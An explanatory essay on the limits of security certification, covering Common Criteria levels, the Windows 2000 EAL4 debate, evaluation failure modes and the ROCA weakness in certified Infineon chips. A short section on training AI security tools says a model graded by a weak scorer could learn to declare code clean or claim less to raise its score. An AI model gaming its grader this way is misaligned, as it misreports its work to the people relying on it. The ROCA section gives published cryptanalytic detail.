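# Security certification and what it says about the absence of flaws

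## What a security certificate says

In security certification, an authority confirms that an independent examiner has checked a product against written requirements. Governments rely on certification when they choose computers, chips and network equipment, and aviation regulators ask for something similar before they approve the software in an aircraft. An agency that buys a firewall cannot take it apart and audit the code, so it relies on an examiner who has done part of that work. The rules for this process are called a certification scheme.

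Three schemes are in wide use. The Common Criteria is an international standard for nearly every kind of IT product. *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026), a survey by a former evaluator, reports that national authorities run the scheme, more than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and US agencies need certified products for their national security systems. FIPS 140 is a North American standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that does the encrypting inside a declared boundary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs it with a Canadian partner agency, and US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive data. DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software that addresses accidental failures but not attacks. RTCA, a US industry body, wrote it with its European counterpart, and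 regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration accept it as a way for manufacturers to show that their software is fit to fly.

Certification of computer security began with a US defence study of how to protect classified data in computers that many people used at once. The Pentagon's research agency organised a task force for the study in 1967, and its chairman, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, wrote the final report. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating how effective a system's security controls are. He also called it "virtually impossible to verify" that a large software system is completely free of errors. So he asked for examiners from outside the design group, for a phase in which they deliberately try to break in, and ideally for a numerical estimate of the probability that the system would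 leak. The government eventually adopted classes instead of probabilities. In August 1983 a centre inside the National Security Agency published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, with classes from D (minimal protection) up to A1 (verified design). Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts how vendors and examiners argued for years over what its wording required. One entry in their shared online forum explained "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The US centre accepted only US vendors, other countries set up their own schemes, and at the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria replaced both the US scheme and the others. The standard is still being revised, and the fifth edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*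 (2026), came out in May 2026.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

A working attack proves that a product has a flaw, and anyone with the same product can repeat the attack to check. A public register gives each known vulnerability a numbered record, called a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). There is no similar register of products shown to have no flaws. If ten experts attack a product for a month and fail, the product may be sound, or they may have missed an attack that another expert would find. A product with no CVEs may likewise be sound, or it may be that nobody has looked for flaws in it.

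Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, defines *Y* as the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system is outside *Y*, but no observation can show that a system is inside it, because "will avoid" covers the future indefinitely and a system with no incidents so far could still have one later. Herley gives the example of his own password at a major online retailer, six lowercase characters that he had used for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show whether the password was secure.

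Certification gets around this problem in a standard way, by replacing *Y* with *Y*<sub>g</sub>, the set of systems that meet every goal on a list. Herley points out that one can observe whether a system belongs to *Y*<sub>g</sub>, but not whether it belongs to *Y*. The two sets may differ, because an attacker can harm a system that meets every goal by using a method that the list's writers did not think of.

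Herley somewhat overstates what one can observe, though. An examiner can check in an afternoon that a device stores an audit log, but "the device accepts no forged certificate" is a claim about every certificate that anyone could forge, and testing it runs into the same asymmetry as before, on a smaller scale. Security requirements include many of both kinds.

His argument also implies that evidence can add goals to the list but cannot remove them. When a new attack shows that the goals were insufficient, the list's writers can add another. To show that a goal was unnecessary, someone would have to produce a system that lacks it and is known to be secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

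A mathematical proof covers all cases at once, but only under its assumptions about the attacker and the machine. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel for which researchers proved that information flows through storage only where the security policy permits. Five years later, Spectre was disclosed, a flaw in the underlying processors that leaks secrets through a side channel (a physical trace of a computation, here its timing). The paper counts this as a violation of the proved property. One could also say that the theorem, which was about storage, remained true, and that the processor did something the theorem had never covered. The secrets leak under either description, but the two lead to very different judgments of the proof. Security certificates are ambiguous in the same way.

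*Guarantees in Security* (2024), a later version of the same paper, concludes that security claims have to develop as scientific theories do, with each counterexample forcing a revision. That seems right as a description of research, but it is an awkward fit for a certification body, which issues a verdict on a particular date.

### Five parts, and an invented lock

Certificates under all these schemes have five parts: a claim, a boundary, an examiner, evidence and a verdict. As a hypothetical example, the maker of an office door lock with a keypad wants a certificate for version 2.1 of the lock's firmware.

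The maker of a lock might claim that it opens only after somebody types the right six-digit PIN, and that it installs new firmware only if the firmware carries the maker's digital signature. Under the Common Criteria, the maker puts these claims in a document called the Security Target. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from an evaluation laboratory, describes the Security Target as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on the product's exact security properties and the exact scope of the evaluation. A Security Target can adopt a Protection Profile, which is a shared set of requirements for one kind of product. The US scheme now requires products to match their profile exactly, with nothing added or left out.

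The lock's certificate covers firmware version 2.1 running on the lock's own processor. The maker excluded the lock's Bluetooth connection to a phone app, and the certificate applies only with Bluetooth switched off. The maker also assumes that only trusted staff can reach the inner side of the door. In Common Criteria terms, the part the certificate covers is the target of evaluation, and the exact version and settings are the evaluated configuration.

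Buyers pay too little attention to the boundaries of an evaluation. Patel, who worked at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, describes how a vendor can assign a security function to the product's environment. If the vendor states in the Security Target that a company's central directory handles logins, the laboratory assumes that login is secure and does not test it. He writes that each such exclusion may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University describes a certified network camera that her team came across. Its documents listed a trusted network interface as an assumption, although most attacks on a network camera would be expected to come through that interface. She infers that the laboratory probably never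 tested the interface.

The examiner is a laboratory that a national authority has accredited, and the authority reviews the laboratory's work before it issues anything.

For evidence, the laboratory reads the lock's design documents, checks that a tampered update fails to install, and builds a robot finger that types all one million PINs to confirm that exactly one opens the door. Real evaluations also catch many false claims this way. Patel describes a typical case in which a Security Target lists twelve sets of encryption algorithms, but the evaluator finds only nine when watching the device negotiate connections.

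He also describes a difficulty that follows from the asymmetry above. A successful login leaves a clear record, but when a device correctly refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording contains an encrypted exchange and then a closed connection. It would look much the same if the device had closed the connection for an unrelated reason. Part of the evidence that a protection worked therefore comes from the evaluator's notes. Outsiders cannot read those notes in full, because Common Criteria authorities publish the Security Target and a summary report but keep the laboratory's technical report private.

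A security certificate is a dated record that a product passed an evaluation. A Common Criteria certificate is usually valid for five years and may include an evaluation assurance level, a grade from 1 to 7 for how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product.

Now suppose that people find four flaws in the lock over the following year.

1. Anyone within radio range can open the door by imitating the phone app. Nearly every customer uses the app. The certificate applies with Bluetooth off, so it remains true.
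2. Version 2.2, which the maker released to fix a battery warning, installs firmware without checking the signature. The certificate is for version 2.1 and remains true.
3. In version 2.1 the keypad beeps at a slightly different pitch for each digit, and a thief who records the beeps from the corridor can work out the PIN. The maker claimed that the lock opens only after somebody types the right PIN. The thief types the right PIN. The certificate remains true.
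4. In version 2.1, with Bluetooth off, the door opens if someone holds down the star and hash keys together for three seconds. A developer had put this in for testing and forgotten it. Here the claim is false, and so is the certificate.

The robot finger could not have found the star-and-hash flaw because it pressed one key at a time. It tested every PIN, but entering PINs is only a small fraction of what a hand can do to a keypad.

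The certificate can be read as true even with this flaw. According to Patel, a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined this version, in this configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, by the prescribed method, and that a national authority reviewed the work. The laboratory did all that. On Patel's wording, the certificate would be false only if the laboratory had skipped part of the job or the authority had never reviewed it, whatever flaws the lock had. Bakhtina goes a little further and calls the certificate a promise about the vendor's claims and the process.

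The narrow reading is defensible, but it makes certificates nearly impossible to refute, so a buyer learns very little from them. In this case, the laboratory wrote "pass" next to a requirement that the lock did not meet. A more useful rule is that a flaw contradicts a certificate when it breaks a claimed property, inside the boundary, in the evaluated configuration, while the stated assumptions hold. By that rule, the flaws involving the app, the update and the beeps do not contradict the lock's certificate, but the one involving the star and hash keys does. Whether a certificate is contradicted does not settle whether the laboratory was careful, because careful laboratories can miss flaws and careless ones can get lucky.

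### The same problem in training an AI system

Developers who train or test an AI system on security work need a scorer, which is a program, model or person that grades each output. A scorer for attacks is fairly easy to build, because it can run each attack against a copy of the software and check whether the attack works.

Defensive AI output (a patch, hardened code, or a report that code has no flaw) is much harder to grade. A scorer can replay the known attack against a patched program and run the program's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything, but it can't replay attacks that nobody has invented. For a report that code has no flaw, there may be no known attack to replay. The scorer can search for flaws itself, and if it finds one, the report was wrong. If it finds none, it still hasn't shown that the code has none, just as the ten experts hadn't after their month.

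False acceptances, which are favourable verdicts on flawed products, patches or reports, matter especially here. A buyer who relies on one gets a flawed product. The damage is wider when a developer trains a system on many of them, because training moves the system toward whatever earned a high score. If a system got full marks for declaring code clean whenever the scorer's own search was weak, training would push it to keep doing so.

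A developer who wants to train a good defender needs a score for "no flaw remains", and observation alone will not provide one. Certification is an established institution that seems to provide it. Its examiners have issued favourable verdicts under written rules for decades, and researchers have since found flaws in many of the products, so the verdicts can be checked against later findings. If most of those flaws resemble the star and hash keys, the examiners were often wrong about what they examined, and a scorer that copied their methods would make the same mistakes. If most resemble the phone app, the examiners may have been right about rather narrow claims. A scorer that copied their methods could then be accurate and still do harm, because an AI system could raise its score by claiming less.

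## Windows 2000 and the Common Criteria levels

In October 2002 the US scheme certified Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system at EAL4, the fourth of the seven Common Criteria levels. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a joint effort of the National Security Agency and NIST, oversaw the scheme. Microsoft (2002) presented the certificate as the result of a multimillion-dollar commitment over several years. Critics replied within days that almost nobody owned the kind of computer it covered.

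### What the certificate covered

The target of evaluation was Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with the third service pack and one specific hotfix, on eight named Compaq and Dell computer models. *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), the claims document that the contractor SAIC wrote for Microsoft, includes in the target the kernel, the file systems, the network drivers, the login process, the shared database of accounts, the file encryption and the hardware. It excludes e-mail services, web-based applications, certificate authority services, firewall functions, and the cables and equipment between the machines' network adaptors.

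Microsoft based its requirements on the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the National Security Agency published in 1999. Under this profile, users must identify themselves before they do anything, the owner of a file decides who else may open it, the system logs security events, and it clears memory before another user gets it. Microsoft added other requirements, such as encryption and limits on disk space.

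The Windows 2000 evaluation assumed that administrators were competent and never careless or hostile, and that authorised users cooperated "in a benign environment". It also assumed that every other system the computer communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security policy. An office PC breaks this last assumption when it opens a web page on somebody else's server.

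The official documents do not quite agree about the users. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to get around the controls, although all of them are cleared for the same level of information. The profile, however, was written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to read the profile as covering a colleague who snoops in the wrong folder but not a determined attacker.

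SAIC both wrote the Security Target and ran the laboratory that evaluated the product against it. The Aerospace Corporation reviewed the work for NIAP. The evaluators followed Microsoft's own guide to install Windows in five setups, including a stand-alone workstation and a domain controller (a server that manages accounts for a network). They ran all of Microsoft's automated security tests on each setup, and each of Microsoft's manual tests on one. Then they wrote tests for areas they thought Microsoft had covered badly or not at all.

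The Security Target also required the evaluators to attack the product. They had to use penetration testing to check that Microsoft had dealt with the vulnerabilities it knew of, look for others independently, and determine whether Windows resisted an attacker of low "attack potential", a score for the time, skill and equipment an attack needs. NIAP's report describes the functional tests in some detail but gives no account of the attacks, including what the evaluators tried and how long the attacks lasted.

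Windows 2000 lacked two things that the profile listed. It had no filter for choosing in advance which events to log, only tools for searching the log afterwards. NIAP ruled that either was meant to be enough, and that the profile listed both because its format had no way to express "or". Windows 2000 also lacked tests to confirm that the underlying machine works as the software expects. Microsoft and SAIC argued that there was no underlying machine because the hardware was part of the target of evaluation. NIAP agreed after "considerable discussion", so including the hardware, which normally gives evaluators more to do, removed a requirement.

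### Shapiro's critique and the defence

Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on secure operating systems at Johns Hopkins University, was debating the certificate on a mailing list by 2 November 2002. According to the profile, it suited environments with a "moderate" level of risk. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" unfortunate and blamed a kind of grade inflation. He thought people in the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated what the levels achieve because they feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult.

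Shapiro made his fuller case in an essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, which was circulating by that December. He argued that a level means nothing until one knows the requirements behind it. If a customer needs software that paints the screen black, a vendor could write software that very reliably paints it red and get that evaluated at EAL4. He then quoted the passage about a non-hostile, well-managed user community and explained what it meant for buyers. They should not connect the computer to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from any developer they don't completely trust, and if an employee turns against them, "you are toast". He thought a more rigorous evaluation would have been pointless, because it would only have given buyers more confidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

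Shapiro had a stake in the argument because he was building a rival research system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7. But he acknowledged that the profile used to evaluate Windows 2000 was the most complete standardised one for operating systems at the time, and that commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux did no better against it.

The defence was that the certificate was never meant to guarantee more than the evaluation covered. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, granted that Shapiro had the general idea, but complained that people misunderstand and often overstate what a level indicates about a product's security. The documents support this defence. NIAP printed the assumptions and stated on the first page of its summary that the report was neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

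Mike Nash, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's security business, told an interviewer on the company's press site that Windows 2000 had the "highest level of security evaluation" with the broadest set of real-world scenarios of any operating system. In *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, Microsoft later called the certification of those systems "a measure of how secure" they were. Microsoft was more precise in the administrators' guide for Windows 2000, where it defined a secure configuration as one that enforces the requirements in the Security Target. A buyer who heard the word "secure" from Nash had no reason to suspect that Microsoft defined it this way.

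In July 2003, the year after the certification, Microsoft published a patch for a bug in how Windows handled remote procedure calls, which are requests from one computer to run a routine on another. An attacker who could reach the machine over a network could take full control of it without an account. In August the Blaster worm used the bug to spread across the internet. Infections from the internet don't contradict the certificate, because Microsoft had assumed a network under single management. But the attack worked equally well from inside such a network, and SAIC had listed the remote procedure call services among the components the evaluation covered.

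If an employee had used the bug against a colleague's computer on a network that met the assumption about management, the claim that only authorised users gain access would have been false. This holds even though the employee was not cooperating, because NIAP had expressly allowed for users who exceed their authority. The claim about low attack potential is harder to judge, because finding the bug took skilled researchers but using it took almost no skill once somebody had published a working attack. I would count the certificate as contradicted on access control and doubtful on resistance to attack.

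### What each level adds

Shapiro also attacked EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork is there but not the numbers. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, which is an overstatement, because the Security Target lists a subset of the source code among the evidence for the evaluators. Microsoft, in contrast, exaggerated how thorough the evaluation was. Its white paper for XP and Server 2003 credited SAIC with "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", but EAL4 does not require exhaustive testing.

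The table follows version 3.1 of the standard, from 2006, which introduced the AVA_VAN grades for vulnerability analysis. Each level includes the requirements of the level below it. "Semiformal" means written in a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as a state diagram, and "formal" means written in mathematics.

| Level and official name | Design documents | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
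|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description of the security interfaces | Evaluators test some functions themselves | AVA_VAN.1, basic attacker |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Security architecture and a design divided into subsystems | Developer supplies tests, and evaluators repeat a sample | AVA_VAN.2, basic attacker |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | More detail on interfaces and subsystems | Developer's tests cover every security interface and subsystem | AVA_VAN.2, basic attacker |
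| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete interface description, design down to modules, source code that evaluators sample | As at EAL3 | AVA_VAN.3, enhanced-basic attacker |
| EAL5, semiformally designed and tested | Semiformal descriptions and well-structured code | Tests reach every module | AVA_VAN.4, moderate attacker |
| EAL6, semiformally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy, and a complete mapping between design and code | Tests exercise each interface completely | AVA_VAN.5, high attacker |
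| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal interface specification and formal top-level design | Tests go down to the code, and evaluators repeat all of them | AVA_VAN.5, high attacker |

At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluators search public sources for known flaws that might apply to the product, and try to exploit them. At AVA_VAN.2 they also read the design documents and manuals to find other weaknesses to test. At AVA_VAN.3 they also examine the source code, and at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 they search methodically and assume a stronger attacker. Even at AVA_VAN.5 they conclude only that attackers up to a given strength would fail, and they base this on the attacks they thought of.

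Many vendors stopped at EAL4 because of cost. An October 2002 news story, reposted on Information Security News, listed Windows, Sun's Solaris and Oracle's databases among the EAL4 products. It also cited the standard's description of EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible. That description applies to existing product lines. A vendor who wants EAL6 generally has to design the product for it from the start.

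A vendor can also add individual requirements to a level, which is then marked with a plus sign. A reader's comment under TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes one vendor's boast that its EAL4+ was "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings". For Windows 2000, the plus stood for systematic flaw remediation, meaning that Microsoft had a procedure for receiving reports of flaws and sending out fixes. It did not indicate greater resistance to attack. A customer who installed one of those fixes no longer had the evaluated configuration, which was service pack 3 with a single hotfix. Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 2000 in 2010, but sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, a record in a database of certificates, lists the certificate as valid until September 2012.

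### Formal methods at the top levels

At EAL6 the developer writes the security policy as a mathematical model and proves that the model is consistent. At EAL7 the developer also specifies the interfaces and the top-level design formally, and proves that the two match.

INTEGRITY-178B, an aircraft operating-system kernel from Green Hills Software, received a US certificate at EAL6+ in 2008. It is a separation kernel, which divides one processor into partitions and lets information pass between them only through permitted channels. Engineers modelled the kernel in ACL2, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the model keeps the partitions apart. Reviewers checked the model against the kernel's code by hand.

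*Mind the Gap* (Beckert, Bruns and Grebing, 2010) criticizes the Common Criteria for not requiring anyone to verify the program itself, even though developers use formal models throughout high-assurance certification and tools for verifying programs had improved greatly. A proof about a design remains valid even if a programmer implements the design wrongly. Evaluators do read the code at these levels, but they can overlook a mistake that a proof would expose. No Common Criteria level requires a proof that extends down to the C code, as researchers produced for seL4, the kernel whose proof did not cover Spectre.

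### Nine ways an evaluation fails

Patel's *SoK* sorts the failures of evaluations into nine classes, in the order in which the work happens:

1. **Scope.** The vendor draws the boundary so wide that it can't supply evidence for everything inside, or so narrow that it omits what customers use.
2. **Profile.** The product lacks something that the profile demands, such as storage for its own audit log.
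3. **Behaviour.** The paperwork is in order, but the device does something else, for example accepting a deliberately broken chain of certificates.
4. **Evidence.** The vendor's documents describe what the product is for instead of what its interfaces do, or a test record doesn't match the exact build.
5. **Cryptography.** The vendor makes its most exact claims about code and chips that it bought from others.
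6. **Test coverage.** The claims are true, but the tests reach mainly the parts that are easy to test.
7. **Vulnerability analysis.** Buyers imagine a far more searching attack than the rules require.
8. **Guidance.** The manual does not lead to the evaluated configuration, or a reboot undoes a setting.
9. **Drift.** The vendor patches the product and administrators change its settings, while the certificate stays as it was.

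Patel traces seven of the nine to decisions a vendor could have made differently. He attributes the other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, to how certification works.

Test coverage is uneven for practical reasons. An evaluator can connect to a device acting as a server from a laptop full of test tools and vary one detail at a time, but a device acting as a client has to start the connection itself, and the evaluator sometimes has to copy the tools onto it. Evaluators also test settings one at a time. No prescribed test covers combinations of settings, and the vulnerability survey is too shallow to make up for that.

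In evaluations against a US profile, the vulnerability analysis is a search of public sources like the one at AVA_VAN.1. It assumes a basic attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, but products that governments buy for national security attract much better attackers. The evaluator also needs to know which components to search for. If the vendor never disclosed that the device contains an old encryption library, nobody looks up that library's flaws. The method prescribes no step for finding an unknown flaw, and hardly could. How deep the search goes depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel still thinks the search is worthwhile because, with an honest list of components, it reliably catches inherited flaws and simple mistakes.

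Evaluators spend most of their day making things fail on purpose, because a security requirement is usually that something must not happen. Patel finds such requirements harder to test at every stage. The evaluator first has to cause the bad event, and some events, such as a failing source of randomness, may require a special build from the vendor, different from the one on sale. The device then has to refuse for the right reason. If it rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error, it has not passed. Finally, the evaluator has to show a reviewer that reason, but an encrypted recording hides it, as with the wrong password. Patel suggests that vendors make their devices log why they refused.

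By the end of an evaluation, the laboratory knows which requirements it tested thoroughly and which barely, how far it searched for flaws, and in which settings the results hold. The certificate shows only whether the product was certified. Some of the detail is public, as it was for Windows 2000, but few buyers open the documents. Patel proposes machine-readable certificates that include more than the verdict, but wonders whether purchasing departments would use the extra information. The reception of the Windows 2000 certificate gives some reason to doubt that they would.

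His account rests on one evaluator's work at one laboratory under the US scheme. He makes no claim about how often any of the nine failures occurs. He has the least experience with vulnerability analysis, the class that matters most for judging whether flaws remain, and he reconstructs it mainly from published sources.

### From levels to exact conformance

NIAP has since replaced the levels with exact conformance, which requires a product's security claims to match a Protection Profile exactly. Vendors can choose only among options the profile permits, and the profile comes with published tests for each requirement. Under these rules, Microsoft could not have added its own requirements, and any choice between two kinds of audit filter would have to appear in the profile.

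Buyers can compare two firewalls fairly because both laboratories followed the same steps, but they no longer have a choice of levels of increasing depth. An EAL4 evaluation under version 3.1 assumes an attacker with enhanced-basic potential, whereas the vulnerability survey in a US profile evaluation assumes one with basic potential. Shapiro had complained that a buyer learns nothing from a level without its requirements, and exact conformance addresses this by specifying fixed requirements. It does little about his other complaint, that the requirements were too weak for the attackers a computer would meet.

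Much of the world still evaluates by level. Since 2014, countries that recognise each other's certificates have done so only up to EAL2, unless the product follows an internationally agreed profile. The 2022 revision of the standard, CC:2022, supports both approaches. It makes exact conformance part of the standard, adds a Part 4 on how to write evaluation activities for particular kinds of product, and moves the levels to a Part 5 of ready-made packages. It keeps the individual checks that evaluators perform.

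CC:2022 still certifies a fixed version in a fixed configuration. Patel doubts that this can work for a cloud service that its operator changes every week, since the tested build may have been replaced long before the certificate is issued. He also sees a difficulty with machine-learning components. Evaluators can check a list of permitted encryption algorithms one entry at a time, but a trained model's behaviour is not a list, and it isn't clear what a requirement for such a model should state.

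## Certified security chips that leaked private keys

Unlike Microsoft with Windows 2000, the maker of a smart card cannot assume a friendly environment. Passports, bank cards and login keys spend years in the hands of strangers, a few of whom have laboratories. The chip inside each device holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages or decrypt data, and it must do so without revealing the key. Makers of such chips therefore usually claim AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis.

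Between 2017 and 2024, researchers outside the certification system recovered private keys from several certified chips. The makers had claimed that the chips resisted skilled attackers, so it was much harder than it had been for Windows to argue that no one had promised such protection.

### How evaluators score an attack

With enough time and money, an attacker can extract a key from almost any chip, so evaluators estimate how much effort the easiest attack would take. They assign points for each kind of effort, and the sum is the attack potential. European certification bodies share a points table for smart cards and similar devices. Evaluators using it score most factors twice, once for devising the attack and once for repeating it on another device with the instructions at hand.

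| Factor | Points for devising the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0, under a day 1, under a week 2, under a month 3, longer 5 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, experts in several fields 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6 or more | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Number of devices needed | From 0 for fewer than ten to 3 for more than a hundred | From 0 to 6 |
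| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, custom-built 5, several custom-built tools 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Open samples | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6 | Not counted |

Open samples are devices on which the attacker can run any software or already knows the keys. They make an attack much easier to develop, so an attack that uses them scores higher if the maker guards them closely.

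To pass at AVA_VAN.5, a chip must resist every attack that scores below 31 points. The limit is 25 points for AVA_VAN.4, 21 for AVA_VAN.3 and 16 for the two lowest grades. The Common Criteria's general method, which evaluators use for products such as firewalls, counts each factor once and sets the limit for AVA_VAN.5 at 25.

In EUCLEAK, a 2024 attack on Infineon's chips, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab held a probe near a login key while it signed messages, and computed the private key from the chip's electromagnetic radiation. The following score for the attack's difficulty is illustrative, not official. Devising the attack took more than a month (5 points), an expert (5) and specialised equipment (3). Repeating it might take less than a day (3), an expert (4) and the same equipment (4). The other factors add no points, because the design knowledge was public, the attack needed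 only a few devices, and Roche practised on a programmable card that anyone could buy. The total is 24, so a chip with this weakness should pass at AVA_VAN.3 but not at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

An evaluator could argue for a higher score. The attack combines electronics with cryptography, and if that counts as requiring experts in several fields, the total rises to 28. If the probe and its software also count as custom-built equipment, the total rises to 32 and the chip passes at AVA_VAN.5.

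### ROCA

RSA is one of the most common methods of signing and encrypting. A device picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret and publishes their product *N*. Anyone who can split *N* into *p* and *q* can work out the private key, so the device must choose its primes unpredictably.

Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, supplied a software library that generated RSA keys on the chip itself. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime from this library had the form

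*p* = *k*·*M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

where "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. For a given key length *M* is fixed, and it is the product of the first 39 primes or more. Only *k* and *a* differ from one prime to the next. The researchers had neither the library's source code nor its compiled code. They inferred the formula from statistical patterns in a large number of keys that they had generated on cards and exported.

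The formula probably saved time on slow chips, because a number of this form is never divisible by the small primes in *M*, so the chip wastes less effort on candidates that turn out not to be prime. Certification gave makers another reason to construct primes instead of drawing them at random, because FIPS 140-2 required *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 each to have a large factor. Primes can be constructed without this flaw. Nemec and colleagues point to a similar published method for smart cards that uses a fresh random value where Infineon used the constant 65537.

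The flaw can be seen with a small *M*, such as 2·3·5·7 = 210. A large prime can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, those that share no factor with it. But 65537 leaves the remainder 17, and the powers of 17 leave only twelve remainders before they repeat: 1, 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109 and 173. A library that used this *M* could never produce a prime with any of the other 36 remainders.

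The public key reveals the flaw because multiplication preserves the pattern. Take *p* = 227 and *q* = 257, which leave remainders of 17 and 47 when divided by 210. Their product is 58,339, which leaves 169, another number on the list. The product's remainder is always on the list because multiplying two powers of 17 gives another power of 17. With *M* = 210, a key without the flaw would have a one in four chance of being on the list, but with the library's real *M* the chance is about 1 in 2<sup>154</sup> even for the shortest keys. Checking whether a key's remainder is on the list takes microseconds on a laptop. Nemec and colleagues tested three million keys from the library and a million from OpenSSL, a widely used free library, and the test classified all of them correctly.

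#### From a pattern to a private key

In a 512-bit RSA key, each prime has 256 bits, but the formula gives it only 99 bits of randomness, 37 in *k* and 62 in *a*. That still leaves far too many possible primes to try one by one. The researchers therefore adapted an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s, which can compute all of *p* from about half its bits. Knowing the remainder of *p* after division by a large *n*-bit number is as useful as knowing *n* bits of *p*.

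The attacker doesn't know the remainder, but can guess *a* and run Coppersmith's algorithm on each guess. For a 2048-bit key this would take about 2<sup>255</sup> guesses, far too many to try. However, *M* is much larger than the algorithm needs, and a prime that has the special form for *M* also has it for any divisor of *M*. So the attacker can drop the factors of *M* that add most to the number of guesses. In the small example, dropping the 7 leaves *M* = 30 and cuts the possible remainders from twelve to four. For 2048-bit keys the researchers reduced *M* from 971 bits to 553, which cut the number of guesses to about 21 billion, each taking a fifth of a second.

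The table gives the worst case that Nemec and colleagues calculated for common key lengths. On average the attack takes half as long.

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon servers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.84 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | $8.13 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
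| 4096 bits | 1.28 × 10<sup>9</sup> years | $3.66 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The 3072-bit keys are harder to break than the 4096-bit ones because the library used the same *M* for them as for 2048-bit keys. Coppersmith's algorithm needs more known bits for a longer key, so the attacker can reduce *M* only slightly.

The researchers factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on a card, used the exported private keys to pick the 24 that their search would reach soonest, and broke each of those within a week. The figure of 140.8 years is therefore a simple extrapolation from the number of guesses and the time each one takes. An attacker could split the work across many computers, and with a thousand cores would need less than two months.

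#### The certificates and the Estonian cards

The flawed RSA library was in chips with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and in devices with FIPS 140-2 certificates. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) traces the flaw to German certificates for Infineon's M7892 chip, among others. These certificates expressly included version 1.02.013 of the library as an option.

Estonia's identity cards contained the library too. Estonians use the cards to file tax forms, run companies and vote online. Nemec and colleagues used a public directory to look up the keys of 130,152 randomly selected citizens, about a tenth of the total, and found the flaw in 71,417 of those keys (55 percent). The keys of all 4,414 e-residents in the sample, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, also had the flaw. A separate sample of 30,471 mobile-phone identities had no flawed keys. The card keys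 were 2048 bits long, so impersonating a chosen person would have cost an attacker at most about $40,000, without touching the card.

According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), a technical blog post, the Estonian authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new digital certificates, which link a card's key to its owner. Officials had found no sign of identity theft.

Other users had the library without knowing it. Nemec and colleagues examined 41 laptops and found it in 10 of them, inside the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores a computer's keys and helps check that nobody has altered its startup software. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), the notice that made the flaw public that October, reported about 760,000 vulnerable keys of all kinds and estimated that the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. The researchers had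 told Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Computer makers could send out new firmware for TPMs, but many smart cards keep the library in memory that nobody can rewrite.

By the rule from the keypad lock, ROCA contradicts the Common Criteria certificates that included the library. The library was inside the boundary, the chips ran the certified version, and the attack did not break any assumption about who could reach the card. The flaw was in how Infineon's library chose primes, not in RSA itself, and OpenSSL's keys of the same length resisted the attack. The best defence of the certificates is a standard sentence in German certification reports, which states that the certifiers did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, but that sentence does not cover a flaw in choosing primes.

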